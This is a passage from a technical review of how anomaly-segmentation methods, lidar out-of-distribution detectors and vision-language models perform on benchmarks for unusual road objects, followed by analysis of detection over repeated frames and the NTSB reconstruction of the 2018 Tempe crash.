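The order of the ten methods is stable at the top and bottom. SynBoost and maximised entropy take the first two places on every dataset, and the ensemble comes last on three and ninth on RoadObstacle21. The order of the middle methods changes a lot. Image resynthesis is third on RoadAnomaly21 and ninth on Fishyscapes Lost & Found, while the Mahalanobis method is ninth on the first and third on the second. The rank correlation between these two datasets is about 0.44, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. A developer who picked the best method on RoadAnomaly21 would have done well on every dataset, but one who picked a middle-ranked method for its speed or simplicity could not have relied on its score carrying over to the others.

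Later methods can be just as uneven. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists the official hidden-test results for several of them. PEBAL, a 2022 method that trains on Cityscapes images with pasted objects, has an AuPRC of 92.4% and an FPR95 of 1.7% on Fishyscapes Static, but 5.0% and 12.9% on RoadObstacle21. The unknown objects in Fishyscapes Static are also pasted, so PEBAL may partly have learned to detect the pasting. Mask2Anomaly carries over much better, with an AuPRC of 95.2% on Fishyscapes Static and 93.3% on RoadObstacle21.

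Scores can differ between the public and hidden images of a single dataset. The two conflicting figures for Mask2Anomaly on Fishyscapes Lost & Found, 69.4% and 46.0%, come from the public and hidden images respectively. DenseHybrid, another method trained with outliers, drops from 69.8% to 43.9%. Tuning to the public images may not explain these drops, because Mask2Anomaly's FPR95 improves on the hidden images, from 9.4% to 4.4%. A smaller share of anomalous pixels in the hidden images would produce this combination, so those images may not be harder.

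### Road pixels or the full frame

Scores on RoadObstacle21 and Lost and Found cover only pixels on the road, whereas scores on RoadAnomaly21 and Fishyscapes Lost & Found cover nearly the whole image. The two test sets made from the Lost and Found recordings share the camera and many of the objects but differ greatly in the area scored. In LostAndFound-NoKnown, normal road fills 15% of the image, and everything beyond the road is left out of the score. In Fishyscapes Lost & Found, the normal pixels included in the score fill 81% of the image.

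Nine of the ten methods have a lower AuPRC on the full frame than on the road alone. Image resynthesis falls from 57.1% to 5.1%, and its FPR95 rises from 8.8% to 29.8%. For maximised entropy, the FPR95 rises from 9.7% to 37.7%. The exception is the void classifier, whose AuPRC rises from 4.4% to 11.7%. The scoring region is probably the main cause, but it may not be the only one, because the images in the two sets are not identical and the Fishyscapes team relabelled theirs. A road is fairly uniform, whereas the area around it has many small details and borders between classes, where a segmentation model is often unsure even though nothing unknown is present.

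Some arithmetic shows how strong the effect can be. A Lost and Found image has about 2.1 million pixels. With the average shares in LostAndFound-NoKnown, about 2,500 of them belong to obstacles and 321,000 to normal road. Suppose again that a model finds 80% of the obstacle pixels and wrongly flags 1% of the normal ones:

- If only the road counts, the model has 2,000 correct pixels and 3,200 false ones, a precision of 39%.
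- If the rest of the image also counts as normal, another 17,700 false pixels come in, and precision drops to 9%.

Scoring only the road can be justified because a car brakes for things in its path, so a false alarm on a church tower may be harmless. Scoring the whole image can also be justified, because a car has to find the road itself, while the benchmark uses an outline drawn by human annotators. If the car's segmentation model mistakes part of the road for pavement, the car will not check that area for obstacles, and a road-only score does not count this error. It also does not count a failure to detect a deer on the verge that is about to cross.

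Xia, Yu and colleagues chose a rule in between for their dataset. An object outside the Cityscapes classes counts as an anomaly only if hitting it would affect the car and it is in the driving area or could move into it. Other unknown objects, such as a billboard beside the road or small twigs, are labelled void. This rule seems closer to what a driver needs, but it depends more on the annotators' judgement.

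### ComsAmy: bad weather and unfamiliar landscapes

The dataset, ComsAmy, has 468 images from the internet, 250 in clear weather and 218 at night or in rain, frost, fog, blizzards or sandstorms. The 48 types of anomaly include animals, unusual vehicles and static obstacles. The settings range from motorways and city streets to deserts and polar regions.

Anomalous pixels make up 13.0% of ComsAmy and 13.8% of RoadAnomaly21, so AuPRC can be compared fairly directly between them. Mask2Anomaly's AuPRC falls from 88.7% on RoadAnomaly21 to 60.7% on ComsAmy, and its FPR95 rises from 14.6% to 60.2%.

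The table splits the results by weather. RPL keeps the segmentation network fixed and adds a small module that learns to detect anomalies. DiffEEL, the team's own training method, uses objects from both an image generator and COCO.

| Method | Clear AuPRC | Clear FPR95 | Adverse AuPRC | Adverse FPR95 | All AuPRC | All FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 32.9 | 68.3 | 19.3 | 83.1 | 25.8 | 75.3 |
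| PEBAL | 40.4 | 55.4 | 21.3 | 84.2 | 31.5 | 68.7 |
| RPL | 65.4 | 43.6 | 49.7 | 61.4 | 59.4 | 50.7 |
| Mask2Anomaly with DiffEEL | 72.9 | 31.5 | 52.3 | 54.1 | 64.8 | 42.5 |

Weather cannot explain all of the drop, although Xia, Yu and colleagues attribute the poor results to it. RPL's AuPRC is 16 points lower on the adverse-weather images than on the clear ones, but no method in the table exceeds 73% even in clear weather, and an extended version of RPL reaches 83.5% on RoadAnomaly21. The landscapes are another likely cause, because sand or open grassland looks unlike any German street.

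The gap between clear and adverse images may not be due to weather alone. The team did not photograph the same scenes in different conditions, so the objects and places also differ. They report that RPL and Mask2Anomaly perform fairly well at night and in frost and fog, but badly in sandstorms, blizzards and rain. These differences are rough estimates because the six conditions have only 218 images between them.

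The evaluation also includes no methods from after 2024. It omits UNO and LARAD, which have an AuPRC above 96% on RoadAnomaly21. They may do much better on ComsAmy, especially LARAD with its broadly pretrained network. On the evidence so far, a score near 90% on RoadAnomaly21 does not mean that a method will find similar objects in places and weather that the dataset lacks.

### Lidar: the STU dataset

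Lidar ought to help with unknown objects, because a sofa sticks up from the road whatever its class. Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* with a car that carried a 128-beam lidar and eight cameras. They recorded 70 sequences with objects on the road, such as a chair, a computer monitor and a surfboard, and split them into 19 for validation and 51 for a hidden test set. They placed the objects themselves in 68 sequences and came across those in the other two while driving.

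The STU team checked that its anomalous objects did not occur in the training data, even in catch-all classes such as "other object". Bins, lamps and parking meters do occur there, so they are not scored. The labels reach 150 m, but the score covers only points within 50 m of the car, because the labels in SemanticKITTI, the main training dataset, end there. A car needs about 50 m to stop from 70 km/h on a dry road, so STU scores don't measure whether a model can detect an object in time at motorway speed.

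The STU team adapted five methods from camera images to a lidar segmentation network. Deep Ensemble, which combines three networks, had the highest AuPRC on the validation set, at 6.9%. It had come last or second to last in all four camera comparisons by Chan and colleagues, so the ranking of the methods did not carry over either. RbA, which has an AuPRC of 90.9% on RoadAnomaly21, scored 1.6% on the STU validation set and 0.8% on the test set.

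Anomalous points are extremely rare in STU, which partly explains the low scores. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) counts 87,499 anomalous points among the 193.9 million in the validation set, so random guessing would give an AuPRC of about 0.05%. The imaginary model with 80% recall and 1% false alarms would have a precision of only 3% there. Deep Ensemble's AuPRC of 6.9% is therefore about 150 times better than guessing, but its FPR95 of 37.3% confirms that it is weak in absolute terms.

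Several features of lidar make the task hard:

- **Few points per object.** A typical object in STU gets fewer than 50 points on average and is less than a metre high. The beams spread out with distance, so a distant object may get only a handful.
- **No colour or texture.** A camera-based method can notice that a crate has the wrong texture for a road, but a lidar point mainly gives a position.
- **Confident wrong labels.** Nekrasov and colleagues found that networks often label large unknown objects as pedestrians or vehicles. In one example, the network took a chair on the road for a vehicle and was sure of it.
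- **Little to train on.** Pasting in objects is harder than with camera images, because a pasted lidar object needs the right point density for its distance and has to cast a shadow on the points behind it.

### Gains on STU in 2025 and 2026

*Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces REL, which makes unknown examples from the road surface instead of pasting. It takes a patch of road points from a training scan, moves the points closer together, lifts them by 25 to 75 cm and labels them as unknown. The network has a second set of outputs that compete with the known classes, and the anomaly score is the logarithm of the ratio between the two sets. The same team's *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) introduces NDP, which raises parts of the road with a smooth random pattern and learns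 a weight that corrects the score for very common and very rare classes.

ReinSeg adds camera images to LIDO, a lidar method that scores each point by how poorly it fits the known classes. For each occupied cell on the ground, ReinSeg retrieves relevant information from the eight camera images. This information can change a point's features by at most 10% of their size. Without that limit, AuPRC falls to 18.4%.

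| Method | Sensors | Validation AuPRC | Validation FPR95 | Test AuPRC | Test FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Ensemble | lidar | 6.9 | 37.3 | 5.2 | 58.1 |
| REL | lidar | 10.7 | 9.6 | 10.2 | 21.7 |
| LIDO | lidar | 27.5 | 34.9 | – | – |
| ReinSeg | lidar and cameras | 35.7 | 10.6 | – | – |
| NDP | lidar | 74.2 | 1.4 | 61.3 | 3.3 |

Less of ReinSeg's gain comes from the cameras than it appears from the table. Zhang and colleagues first retrained LIDO on STU scans without images, which raised its AuPRC to 30.0% and lowered its FPR95 to 12.9%. Adding ReinSeg's extra layers, still without images, raised AuPRC to 33.0%. The images therefore add about three points of AuPRC and lower FPR95 by about one point. The paper also reports a lower FPR95 for ReinSeg than for REL, but it lists REL at 11.6%, while REL's own paper gives 9.6%, which is better than ReinSeg's. The higher figure may come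 from a later version of the REL paper. The comparison omits NDP, which has twice ReinSeg's AuPRC.

NDP's gain comes largely from the choice of training outliers. With only the artificial bumps as outliers, Li, Xiang and colleagues got an AuPRC of 67.1%. When they added the leftover objects in the training data, such as bins and lamps, as certain examples of unknown objects, AuPRC was 11.0%, apparently because the network learned to find bins and lamps. With the leftover objects labelled as uncertain, it was 74.2%. Without the learned weight that gives the method its name, AuPRC was still 58.7%.

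These are large gains, but many false alarms remain. At the FPR95 threshold, ReinSeg still flags 20.6 million normal points, or about 10,500 per scan, compared with roughly 42 correctly flagged points. NDP would flag about 1,400 normal points per scan.

The object counts are less encouraging. On the hidden test set, NDP finds 26% of the objects, about half the 51% it finds on the validation set. An object counts as found if the predicted and real points overlap with an IoU above 0.5. The share of useful detections is probably higher than 26%, since partly marked objects count as missed. REL finds 34% of the test objects, but the published scores imply about 450 false objects for every 100 real ones, compared with about 38 for NDP.

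A good score on SemanticKITTI does not always carry over to STU. Before STU, researchers tested lidar methods on SemanticKITTI by treating its catch-all classes as unknown objects. On that test, REL has an AuPRC of 67.3% and NDP has 70.1%, which would have given a developer little reason to prefer NDP. On the STU validation set, REL has 10.7% and NDP has 74.2%. UEM, a camera method with 95.6% on RoadAnomaly21, gets 61.7% on SemanticKITTI and 6.8% on STU. Li, Xiang and colleagues blame the limited variety of SemanticKITTI's catch-all classes.

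## Do vision-language models recognise what fixed-class detectors miss?

In tests since 2024, vision-language models have described unusual objects fairly well when someone marked the object for them, but they have found few such objects on their own. These models are trained on images together with text and have no fixed list of classes, so in principle they could both find an unusual object and name it. A fixed-class detector usually draws no box around an object that is missing from its list, and the anomaly methods for segmentation mark such an object without naming it.

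### Words instead of a class list

CLIP, which also suggested class names for CODA, learned from captioned pictures to turn an image and a text into two lists of numbers, or vectors, that are similar when image and text belong together. An open-vocabulary detector does the same for boxes. It computes a vector v for each box and a vector t for each class name that a user types in, and gives the box the name with the highest cosine similarity:

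sim(v, t) = v · t / (|v| · |t|)

The similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. A user can add a class without training anything, but someone still has to think of its name in advance.

Two other kinds of model need no list of classes. An open-ended detector, such as GenerateU, uses a language model to write a name for each box. A vision-language model gives a language model the whole image and a question, and returns an answer in words. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models on Self-driving Corner Cases*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) expect vision-language models to cope better with corner cases because of their broad knowledge of the world.

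### Open-vocabulary detectors on OpenAD

Xia and colleagues scored fixed-class and open detectors on the same OpenAD scenes by the same rules, so the results can be compared directly. In the scores below, a box counts only if it fits the object and its label has a CLIP similarity of at least 0.9 to the true name. "Familiar" classes are those in the nuScenes training data, and all figures are AR in per cent.

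| Detector | Type | nuScenes scenes, familiar classes | nuScenes scenes, new classes | Other datasets, familiar classes | Other datasets, new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | open-vocabulary | 20.5 | 4.2 | 21.3 | 7.4 |
| OWL-ViT v2 | open-vocabulary | 21.4 | 4.7 | 19.0 | 8.0 |
| YOLO-World v2 | open-vocabulary | 18.7 | 10.2 | 20.6 | 7.3 |
| GenerateU | open-ended | 12.7 | 7.2 | 18.8 | 7.3 |
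| Co-DETR (Swin-L) | fixed classes | 45.4 | 0.0 | 26.1 | 0.0 |
| YOLO-World v2 and Co-DETR combined | both | 46.7 | 10.1 | 30.4 | 7.2 |

The open detectors score about as well outside nuScenes as in it, which Xia and colleagues count as good domain generalisation. But these detectors never trained on nuScenes, so both sets of data are new to them. Even outside nuScenes, Co-DETR has a higher AR on familiar classes than any of the open detectors.

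The low scores on new classes are partly due to the text prompts. The testers prompted the open-vocabulary detectors with the common classes of all five source datasets, plus "object that affects traffic" and "others". A detector might draw a perfect box around a cement block and label it "object that affects traffic", but that label would be unlikely to reach a similarity of 0.9 to "cement block". The prompts can't be the whole explanation, since GenerateU generates its own labels and does no better.

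However, the choice of scenes probably favours these models. Xia and colleagues used a vision-language model to search the recordings for unusual objects, so objects that such models tend to overlook were less likely to get into OpenAD. They also used one to name the objects, and people checked the results. Of the three models they tried, InternVL 1.5 did best, naming about 90% of objects correctly overall but only about 65% of 30 difficult examples. They single out open manholes and fallen wires, both of which a car should avoid, as hard for such models.

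Open detectors also produce false alarms. They often box things that don't matter for driving, such as the sky, or box several parts of one object separately. YOLO-World has an AP of 10.2 on OpenAD, compared with 16.2 for Co-DETR.

A car also needs to know how far away an object is, so Xia and colleagues built a converter that uses estimated depth and lidar to turn YOLO-World's 2D boxes into 3D boxes. It reaches an AR of 13.8% on new classes in nuScenes scenes and 9.8% elsewhere, while BEVFusion, a fixed-class detector that also uses cameras and lidar, has 0.0% on both. These figures are higher than YOLO-World's 2D figures in the table, probably because the 3D score accepts any box whose centre is within a set distance (between 0.5 and 4 m) of the object's centre, while the 2D score requires a close overlap.

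On familiar classes, BEVFusion scores 59.9% in nuScenes scenes, compared with 25.5% for the open-vocabulary detector, but only 20.6% in other scenes, compared with 31.3%. Merging the boxes from both detectors raises the scores to 62.1% in nuScenes scenes and 35.4% elsewhere, and keeps the scores on new classes. These results suggest that an open-vocabulary detector is worth adding to a fixed-class detector but can't replace it.

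### CODA-LM: questions about corner cases

CODA-LM tests whether vision-language models can describe corner cases in words. Chen and colleagues wrote questions and reference answers for the images of the extended CODA, and kept 500 of them for the test. There are three tasks:

- **General perception.** The model describes everything in the scene that affects driving, such as vehicles, pedestrians, signs and barriers, and explains why each matters.
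- **Region perception.** A red rectangle marks one object. The model describes it and explains how it affects the car.
- **Driving suggestion.** The model gives advice on how to drive in the scene.

GPT-4V, a vision-language model from OpenAI, drafted the reference answers, and people corrected them. To grade a model, Chen and colleagues give GPT-4 the model's answer, the reference answer and a few graded examples, but not the image, and GPT-4 returns a mark from 1 to 10. In the general perception task, it deducts marks for any object that the reference doesn't mention. Chen and colleagues first tried GPT-4V as the grader, with the image, but its marks agreed with human judgement only about 70% of the time. Text-only GPT-4 agreed more often, and people still revised its marks before publication.

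The scale starts at 1, so a model that gets everything wrong scores 1.0. One early model, MiniGPT-v2, scored 1.0 on driving suggestions.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built UniVLT, the model in *Towards Safe Mobility*, by training the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-VL on about 727,000 questions and answers about driving, including CODA-LM's. The table gives its scores alongside others from the same paper, and two results from Chen and colleagues for comparison.

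| Model | Trained on CODA-LM | General perception | Region perception | Driving suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V (2024 result) | no | 5.75 | 5.63 | 6.33 |
| CODA-VLM (2024 result) | yes | 5.50 | 7.77 | 5.81 |
| LLaVA-OV 7B | no | 1.33 | 3.06 | 2.68 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | no | 4.37 | 5.07 | 5.20 |
| InternVL2.5 8B | no | 3.91 | 6.04 | 5.22 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | no | 4.54 | 6.92 | 6.08 |
| RoboTron-Drive 8B | yes | 5.15 | 7.66 | 5.68 |
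| UniVLT 7B | yes | 5.18 | 7.25 | 5.62 |

All the models from 2025 and 2026 score higher when a rectangle marks the object than when they must pick out the important objects themselves. Training on driving data widens this gap. It raised UniVLT's region score 2.2 points above Qwen2.5-VL's, but its general perception score only 0.8 points above.

Huang and colleagues report that UniVLT is best on general perception, but its lead over RoboTron-Drive is only 0.03 points, which is too small to be meaningful on 500 images. They also leave out CODA-VLM, which Chen and colleagues trained on CODA-LM in 2024 and which scores higher than UniVLT on all three tasks. GPT-4V has the highest general perception score in the table, but it may have an advantage because it drafted the reference answers and the grader penalises models for mentioning objects that those answers leave out.

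Qwen3-VL was not specially trained for driving, yet it gives the best driving advice of the models that Huang and colleagues tested. They conclude that good driving suggestions do not require the most accurate perception. I find this less impressive, because advice to slow down and keep a safe distance suits most of these scenes, whether or not the model noticed the unusual object. The grader is supposed to reward specific advice, which should limit this problem.

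### Which objects the models describe well

Hu, Ni and colleagues (2026) break down the region scores by object type in *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently*, using a scale from 10 (lowest) to 100 (highest).

| Model | Vehicles | Pedestrians and cyclists | Cones | Barriers | Signs | Traffic lights | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 48.9 | 40.5 | 54.5 | 39.3 | 48.8 | 54.4 | 40.2 | 46.5 |
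| LLaVA-1.5 7B with added module | 73.0 | 56.1 | 84.9 | 68.3 | 48.2 | 61.4 | 68.3 | 72.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 66.5 | 54.6 | 84.9 | 70.9 | 52.1 | 48.8 | 62.5 | 67.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B with added module | 71.0 | 58.4 | 91.7 | 79.8 | 54.3 | 64.3 | 73.8 | 75.4 |
| InternVL3 8B | 66.9 | 59.6 | 73.3 | 59.7 | 52.3 | 64.4 | 65.5 | 65.4 |
| CODA-VLM | 78.8 | 73.8 | 86.2 | 78.7 | 64.9 | 73.3 | 68.8 | 77.7 |

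These results are the best evidence that training on text helps models recognise objects missing from a detector's class list. The "other" group includes animals and traffic islands, and InternVL3 describes them almost as well as vehicles (65.5 against 66.9). Qwen2.5-VL does better on cones and barriers than on vehicles, even though most driving detectors have no class for cones or barriers. Neither model's scores drop nearly as much on unlisted classes as a fixed-class detector's do. Older models do worse. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 mistook a clearly visible bollard for a traffic light.

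Hu and colleagues add a module to a vision-language model without changing the model itself. They first learn one vector for each object class from labelled CODA-LM images and from synonyms and descriptions that a language model wrote. The module uses these vectors to adjust the image features that go into the language model and to add the names of the three best-matching classes to the question. For LLaVA-1.5, adjusting the features alone raises the overall score from 46.5 to 70.2, and adding the names alone raises it to 55.8.

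The module in effect reintroduces a class list, learned from more than 10,000 labelled examples. It should help with strollers and debris, which occur in the training data, but for an object of a class absent from that data, all three suggested names would be wrong. Wrong suggestions may make the model's answers worse. When Hu and colleagues put every class name into the question instead of the best three, LLaVA-1.5's score fell from 48.8 to 33.1 on signs and from 40.5 to 34.1 on pedestrians and cyclists.

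### Video models and hazardous events

Many corner cases are events, which a single image may not capture. *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (Manalu, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models that answer questions about a series of video frames. Its dataset, DashBench, has 1,709 dashcam clips in 88 categories. The clips average 7.7 seconds, and 890 show collisions while 819 show other hazards, such as a car driving against the traffic.

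Each model received 16 frames per clip and answered five prompts. Two asked what was unusual and what was dangerous. The others asked for a detailed description, a yes-or-no judgement with reasons, and any corner case, after defining the term. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared each answer with a reference description that people had checked. An answer counted only if it matched the cause of the event, the road users involved and the timing.

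| Model | What is unusual? | What is dangerous? | Describe | Judge, with reasons | Find the corner case | "Yes" to a hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.0% | 36.9% | 31.2% | 46.5% | 39.2% | 97.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 32.4% | 35.3% | 29.8% | 39.6% | 35.0% | 94.9% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 18.7% | 20.2% | 16.8% | 25.9% | 21.7% | 72.0% |
| LLaVA-OV-RS, trained on road videos | 6.1% | 14.9% | 11.6% | – | 7.5% | – |

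The scores in the last column are high, but every clip in DashBench shows a hazard, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100%. GPT-5 gave the right explanation for fewer than half of the clips. The dataset has no clips of ordinary driving, so it can't measure how often these models would raise a false alarm. Manalu and colleagues did find models reporting hazards that did not exist, including vehicles.

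GPT-5's score on the same clips varies by up to 26 points with the wording of the prompt. Nearly all the models do worst when the prompt asks for a description without mentioning danger. This prompt is probably closest to a car's situation, since a car isn't told when to look for hazards.

Manalu and colleagues publish no human score to compare with the 46.5%. They kept only clips in which annotators could identify the event from the 16 frames, so a careful person should do well. The GPT-5 version dates from August 2025, so current models may do better.

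DashBench says less about strange objects than its name for the clips, corner cases, suggests. The results by category, which Manalu and colleagues give for the 8B version of Qwen3-VL, pooled over all five prompts, separate the two:

| Category | Clips | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flooded road | 3 | 86.7% |
| Fallen tree | 2 | 70.0% |
| Animal on or near the road | 12 | 63.3% |
| Near-miss | 11 | 7.3% |
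| Car driving against the traffic | 36 | 1.7% |
| Dangerous overtaking | 17 | 0.0% |

The model mostly recognises hazards that are visible in a single frame and misses those that depend on how vehicles move. This pattern is rough, because the first three categories contain only 17 clips in total, but it fits the CODA-LM results, in which similar models describe a marked object fairly well. Choosing better frames helps little. For clips where the event takes up less than half the clip, Manalu and colleagues drew all 16 frames from the event itself, and GPT-5's average over the five prompts rose from 34.4% to 38.2%.

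### What the marks leave out

The region task in CODA-LM gives the model the object's location, which a fixed-class detector fails to supply for a new object. Some vision-language models can output coordinates themselves. Huang and colleagues asked several to locate motorcycles and pedestrians in images from roadside cameras in Singapore, and scored the boxes by F1. UniVLT reached 0.64, Qwen3-VL 0.62 and Qwen2.5-VL 0.45, but InternVL2.5 scored 0.00. They attribute the zero scores to the small size of the objects. Motorcycles and pedestrians are ordinary classes, so unusual objects may be harder to locate.

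A single score for a whole description also hides individual misses. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4V mostly described prominent objects and left out smaller obstacles when asked to describe a scene freely. They had to prompt it for each category in turn to get complete reference answers. A model that describes six cars correctly but omits a crate in the lane may lose only a point or two, even though the vehicle would hit the crate.

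These scores don't measure how long a model takes. A written answer takes longer to produce than a set of boxes, and a car at 50 km/h travels 14 m every second. Manalu and colleagues ran their largest open models on four data-centre processors, which a car could not easily carry.

The graders make mistakes too. Manalu and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V3's verdicts with those of people on 100 clips for each of five models. They measured agreement by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.96, another single model 0.85 and a panel of three cheaper models only 0.54. Even a kappa of 0.96 shows only that the grader compares texts much as people do. If the reference omits a real hazard, a grader that can't see the images will mark a model down for reporting it.

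Scores on the same CODA-LM task also differ between papers. For Qwen2.5-VL 7B on region perception, Huang and colleagues report 5.07 out of 10, while Hu and colleagues report 67.9 out of 100, or about 6.8 out of 10. Neither paper explains the gap. Different versions of the grader or different ways of marking the object could cause it. Chen and colleagues found that marking the object with a red rectangle works much better than giving its coordinates in the prompt. The gap is larger than the differences between most of the leading models, so only comparisons within one paper are very useful.

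### Comparison with the detection scores on CODA

The language scores cannot be compared with the detection scores on CODA. The best detector in the 2022 experiment had an AR of 12.8%, which measures how well it found and boxed objects. UniVLT scored 7.25 out of 10 on region perception, which measures how well its text describes an object that the tester has already found, not the share of corner cases it recognises. The images also differ, because CODA-LM uses the extended dataset.

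A fair comparison would hide the rectangles, have the vision-language model draw a box around every obstacle, and compute AR on the same images with the same limit on the number of boxes. OpenAD comes closest, although its score also depends on names. Planning benchmarks such as *ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which edits hazards into real scenes, instead test whether the planned path avoids the hazard.

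## Do the drops predict failures of vehicles in real traffic?

Most benchmark results come from single networks that process one camera image at a time. A robotaxi combines several kinds of sensor, tracks objects over time and can brake for an obstacle it cannot classify. An AR of 12.8% on CODA may therefore poorly predict how often such a vehicle would hit an unusual object. Good evidence supports this objection, but official documents also describe test vehicles and robotaxis that hit unusual objects or drove into unusual scenes, often after their sensors had detected what was there.

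### Finding obstacles without naming them

The stereo method that Pinggera and colleagues tested on Lost and Found in 2016 needs only two cameras and no class list. It uses the shift d of a point between the two images, which depends on the point's distance Z:

d = f · B / Z

The team's cameras had a focal length f of 2,300 pixels and stood B = 21 cm apart, so a point 20 m away shifts by about 24 pixels between the two images. On a flat road, the shift changes by B/H pixels per image row, where H is the height of the cameras, because each row shows ground at a different distance. The shift stays constant on an upright surface, since all its points are at the same distance. If the cameras are 1.2 m above the road, the road's shift changes by about 0.18 pixels per row. An object 5 cm high and 20 m away fills about six rows, so the shift at its top edge differs from that of bare road by about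 one pixel. At 40 m, the object fills three rows and the difference is half a pixel.

For each small patch of the image, the algorithm fits one plane that lies roughly like a road and one that stands roughly upright. It reports an obstacle if the upright plane explains the two images sufficiently better:

ln p(images | upright plane) − ln p(images | road plane) > ln γ

A higher threshold γ means fewer false alarms and more missed obstacles. With this test, Pinggera and colleagues detected obstacles 5 cm high at 20 m with few false alarms. A vehicle travelling at 40 km/h needs roughly that distance to stop, so the detection comes early enough in slow traffic. But when the team weighted every object equally, the method covered only about 40% of the obstacles' area at an average of three false detections per frame, and it missed a square timber with a low profile.

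In *Detecting Unexpected Obstacles for Self-Driving Cars*, Ramos, Gehrig and colleagues (2016) added a neural network to the stereo method and ran both on a research vehicle at the carmaker Daimler. The network labels each pixel as free road, background or unexpected obstacle, a single class for all small obstacles.

| System on the Lost and Found test set | Obstacles detected | False detections per frame | Frames with a false detection |
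|---|---|---|---|
| Stereo method alone | 55.4% | 0.57 | 28.0% |
| Network alone | 73.8% | 0.10 | 5.3% |
| Both must agree | 42.1% | 0.01 | 0.3% |
| Either is enough | 84.1% | 0.67 | 30.4% |
| Weighted combination | 82.8% | 0.50 | 24.4% |

These figures support combining methods, because the two systems largely miss different obstacles. Accepting a detection from either system found 84.1% of the obstacles. That is closer to the 88% or so expected if their misses were independent than to the 74% expected if the stereo method found only obstacles that the network also found.

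However, the detection rates are generous. An obstacle counts as detected if one vertical strip of the output matches it, a rule Ramos and colleagues call optimistic. The network also trained on other Lost and Found recordings, which contain 26 of the 35 kinds of object in the test set.

False detections were far rarer on ordinary roads than on the Lost and Found dataset. Ramos and colleagues report one every 2 km in practice, or about one every 3,200 frames at 50 km/h and the system's 22 frames per second. On Lost and Found, the weighted combination averaged one every two frames. The researchers explain that the dataset deliberately concentrates rare difficulties, such as drawings on the road and steep changes of slope. Even on ordinary roads, a car that braked for every false detection would brake about every two and a half minutes at that speed.

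Lidar-based detection on CODA provides similar evidence. Li and colleagues tested their proposal pipeline as if it were a detector. The pipeline groups lidar points and then filters the groups using camera images. They used the KITTI part of CODA, which they had selected without the pipeline. The table gives the pipeline's recall at overlap thresholds of 0.5 and a more lenient 0.3.

| Method on CODA's KITTI part | Medium objects, 0.5 | Large objects, 0.5 | Medium objects, 0.3 | Large objects, 0.3 |
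|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 6.7% | 8.3% | 26.4% | 28.8% |
| Lidar groups with camera filters | 23.8% | 44.9% | 39.6% | 63.9% |

The pipeline finds about five times as many large objects as Faster R-CNN at the stricter threshold. The lenient threshold is probably fairer to the pipeline, because its boxes often fit loosely when lidar points are projected inaccurately onto the camera image. But it still misses more than a third of the large objects at that threshold, and Li and colleagues don't report how many false boxes it draws.

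The very low lidar scores on STU do not contradict this result, because STU requires a network to classify an object as belonging to no known class, while an obstacle detector only has to detect that something rises from the road.

### A missed frame and a missed object

A car approaching an obstacle gets many chances to detect it. At 50 km/h, a car that could first see an object at 80 m has about 3.7 seconds before it reaches the 28 m it needs to stop. At ten frames per second, that is 37 frames. If a detector finds the object in each frame with probability r, and the misses are independent, the probability of missing it in all n frames is:

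P(never detected) = (1 − r)ⁿ

Using CODA's best AR of 12.8% as a rough value for r gives a result of 0.6%. If the detector instead finds only the same 12.8% of objects in every frame, the result is 87%, regardless of the number of frames. Results for real detectors lie between these two values.

How much extra frames help depends on why the detector misses the object. Between 80 m and 28 m, an object's area in the image grows about eightfold, so a detector that misses a crate because it looks small will probably find it in a later frame. Glare and motion blur also change from frame to frame. A missing class is still missing in later frames, so a detector that has learned to treat barriers as background may ignore a barrier until the vehicle hits it. Since missing classes explain most of the drop on CODA, extra frames would probably help an ordinary detector much less than the 0.6% suggests.

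Tracking software also tends to require several detections before it confirms an object, because single boxes are often false alarms. If it requires three detections in five frames, and each frame has an independent 12.8% chance of a detection, a given run of five frames meets the requirement less than 2% of the time.

Testers cannot measure the size of the effect with CODA, because its scenes are single images. They could with Lost and Found, which contains labelled sequences, by counting the obstacles that a method misses in every frame before the car comes within stopping distance. Ramos and colleagues come close to this by reporting detection rates by distance, which exceed 90% for obstacles up to 50 m away, but they score each labelled frame separately.

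### The Tempe crash

In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was night, and she was crossing away from any crosswalk. The car carried a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and its software combined their data. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, used the car's records to reconstruct how the software had classified her:

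| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's path |
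| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The sensors detected her early enough for the car to stop. The car was 74 m from the point of collision 3.9 seconds before impact, and under the software's own braking limits it could have stopped from 45 mph (72 km/h) in about 42 m. But whenever her classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily towards the car's lane. It treated any object classified as "other" as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way. It never classified her as a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributes to a design that did not account for people crossing outside crosswalks.

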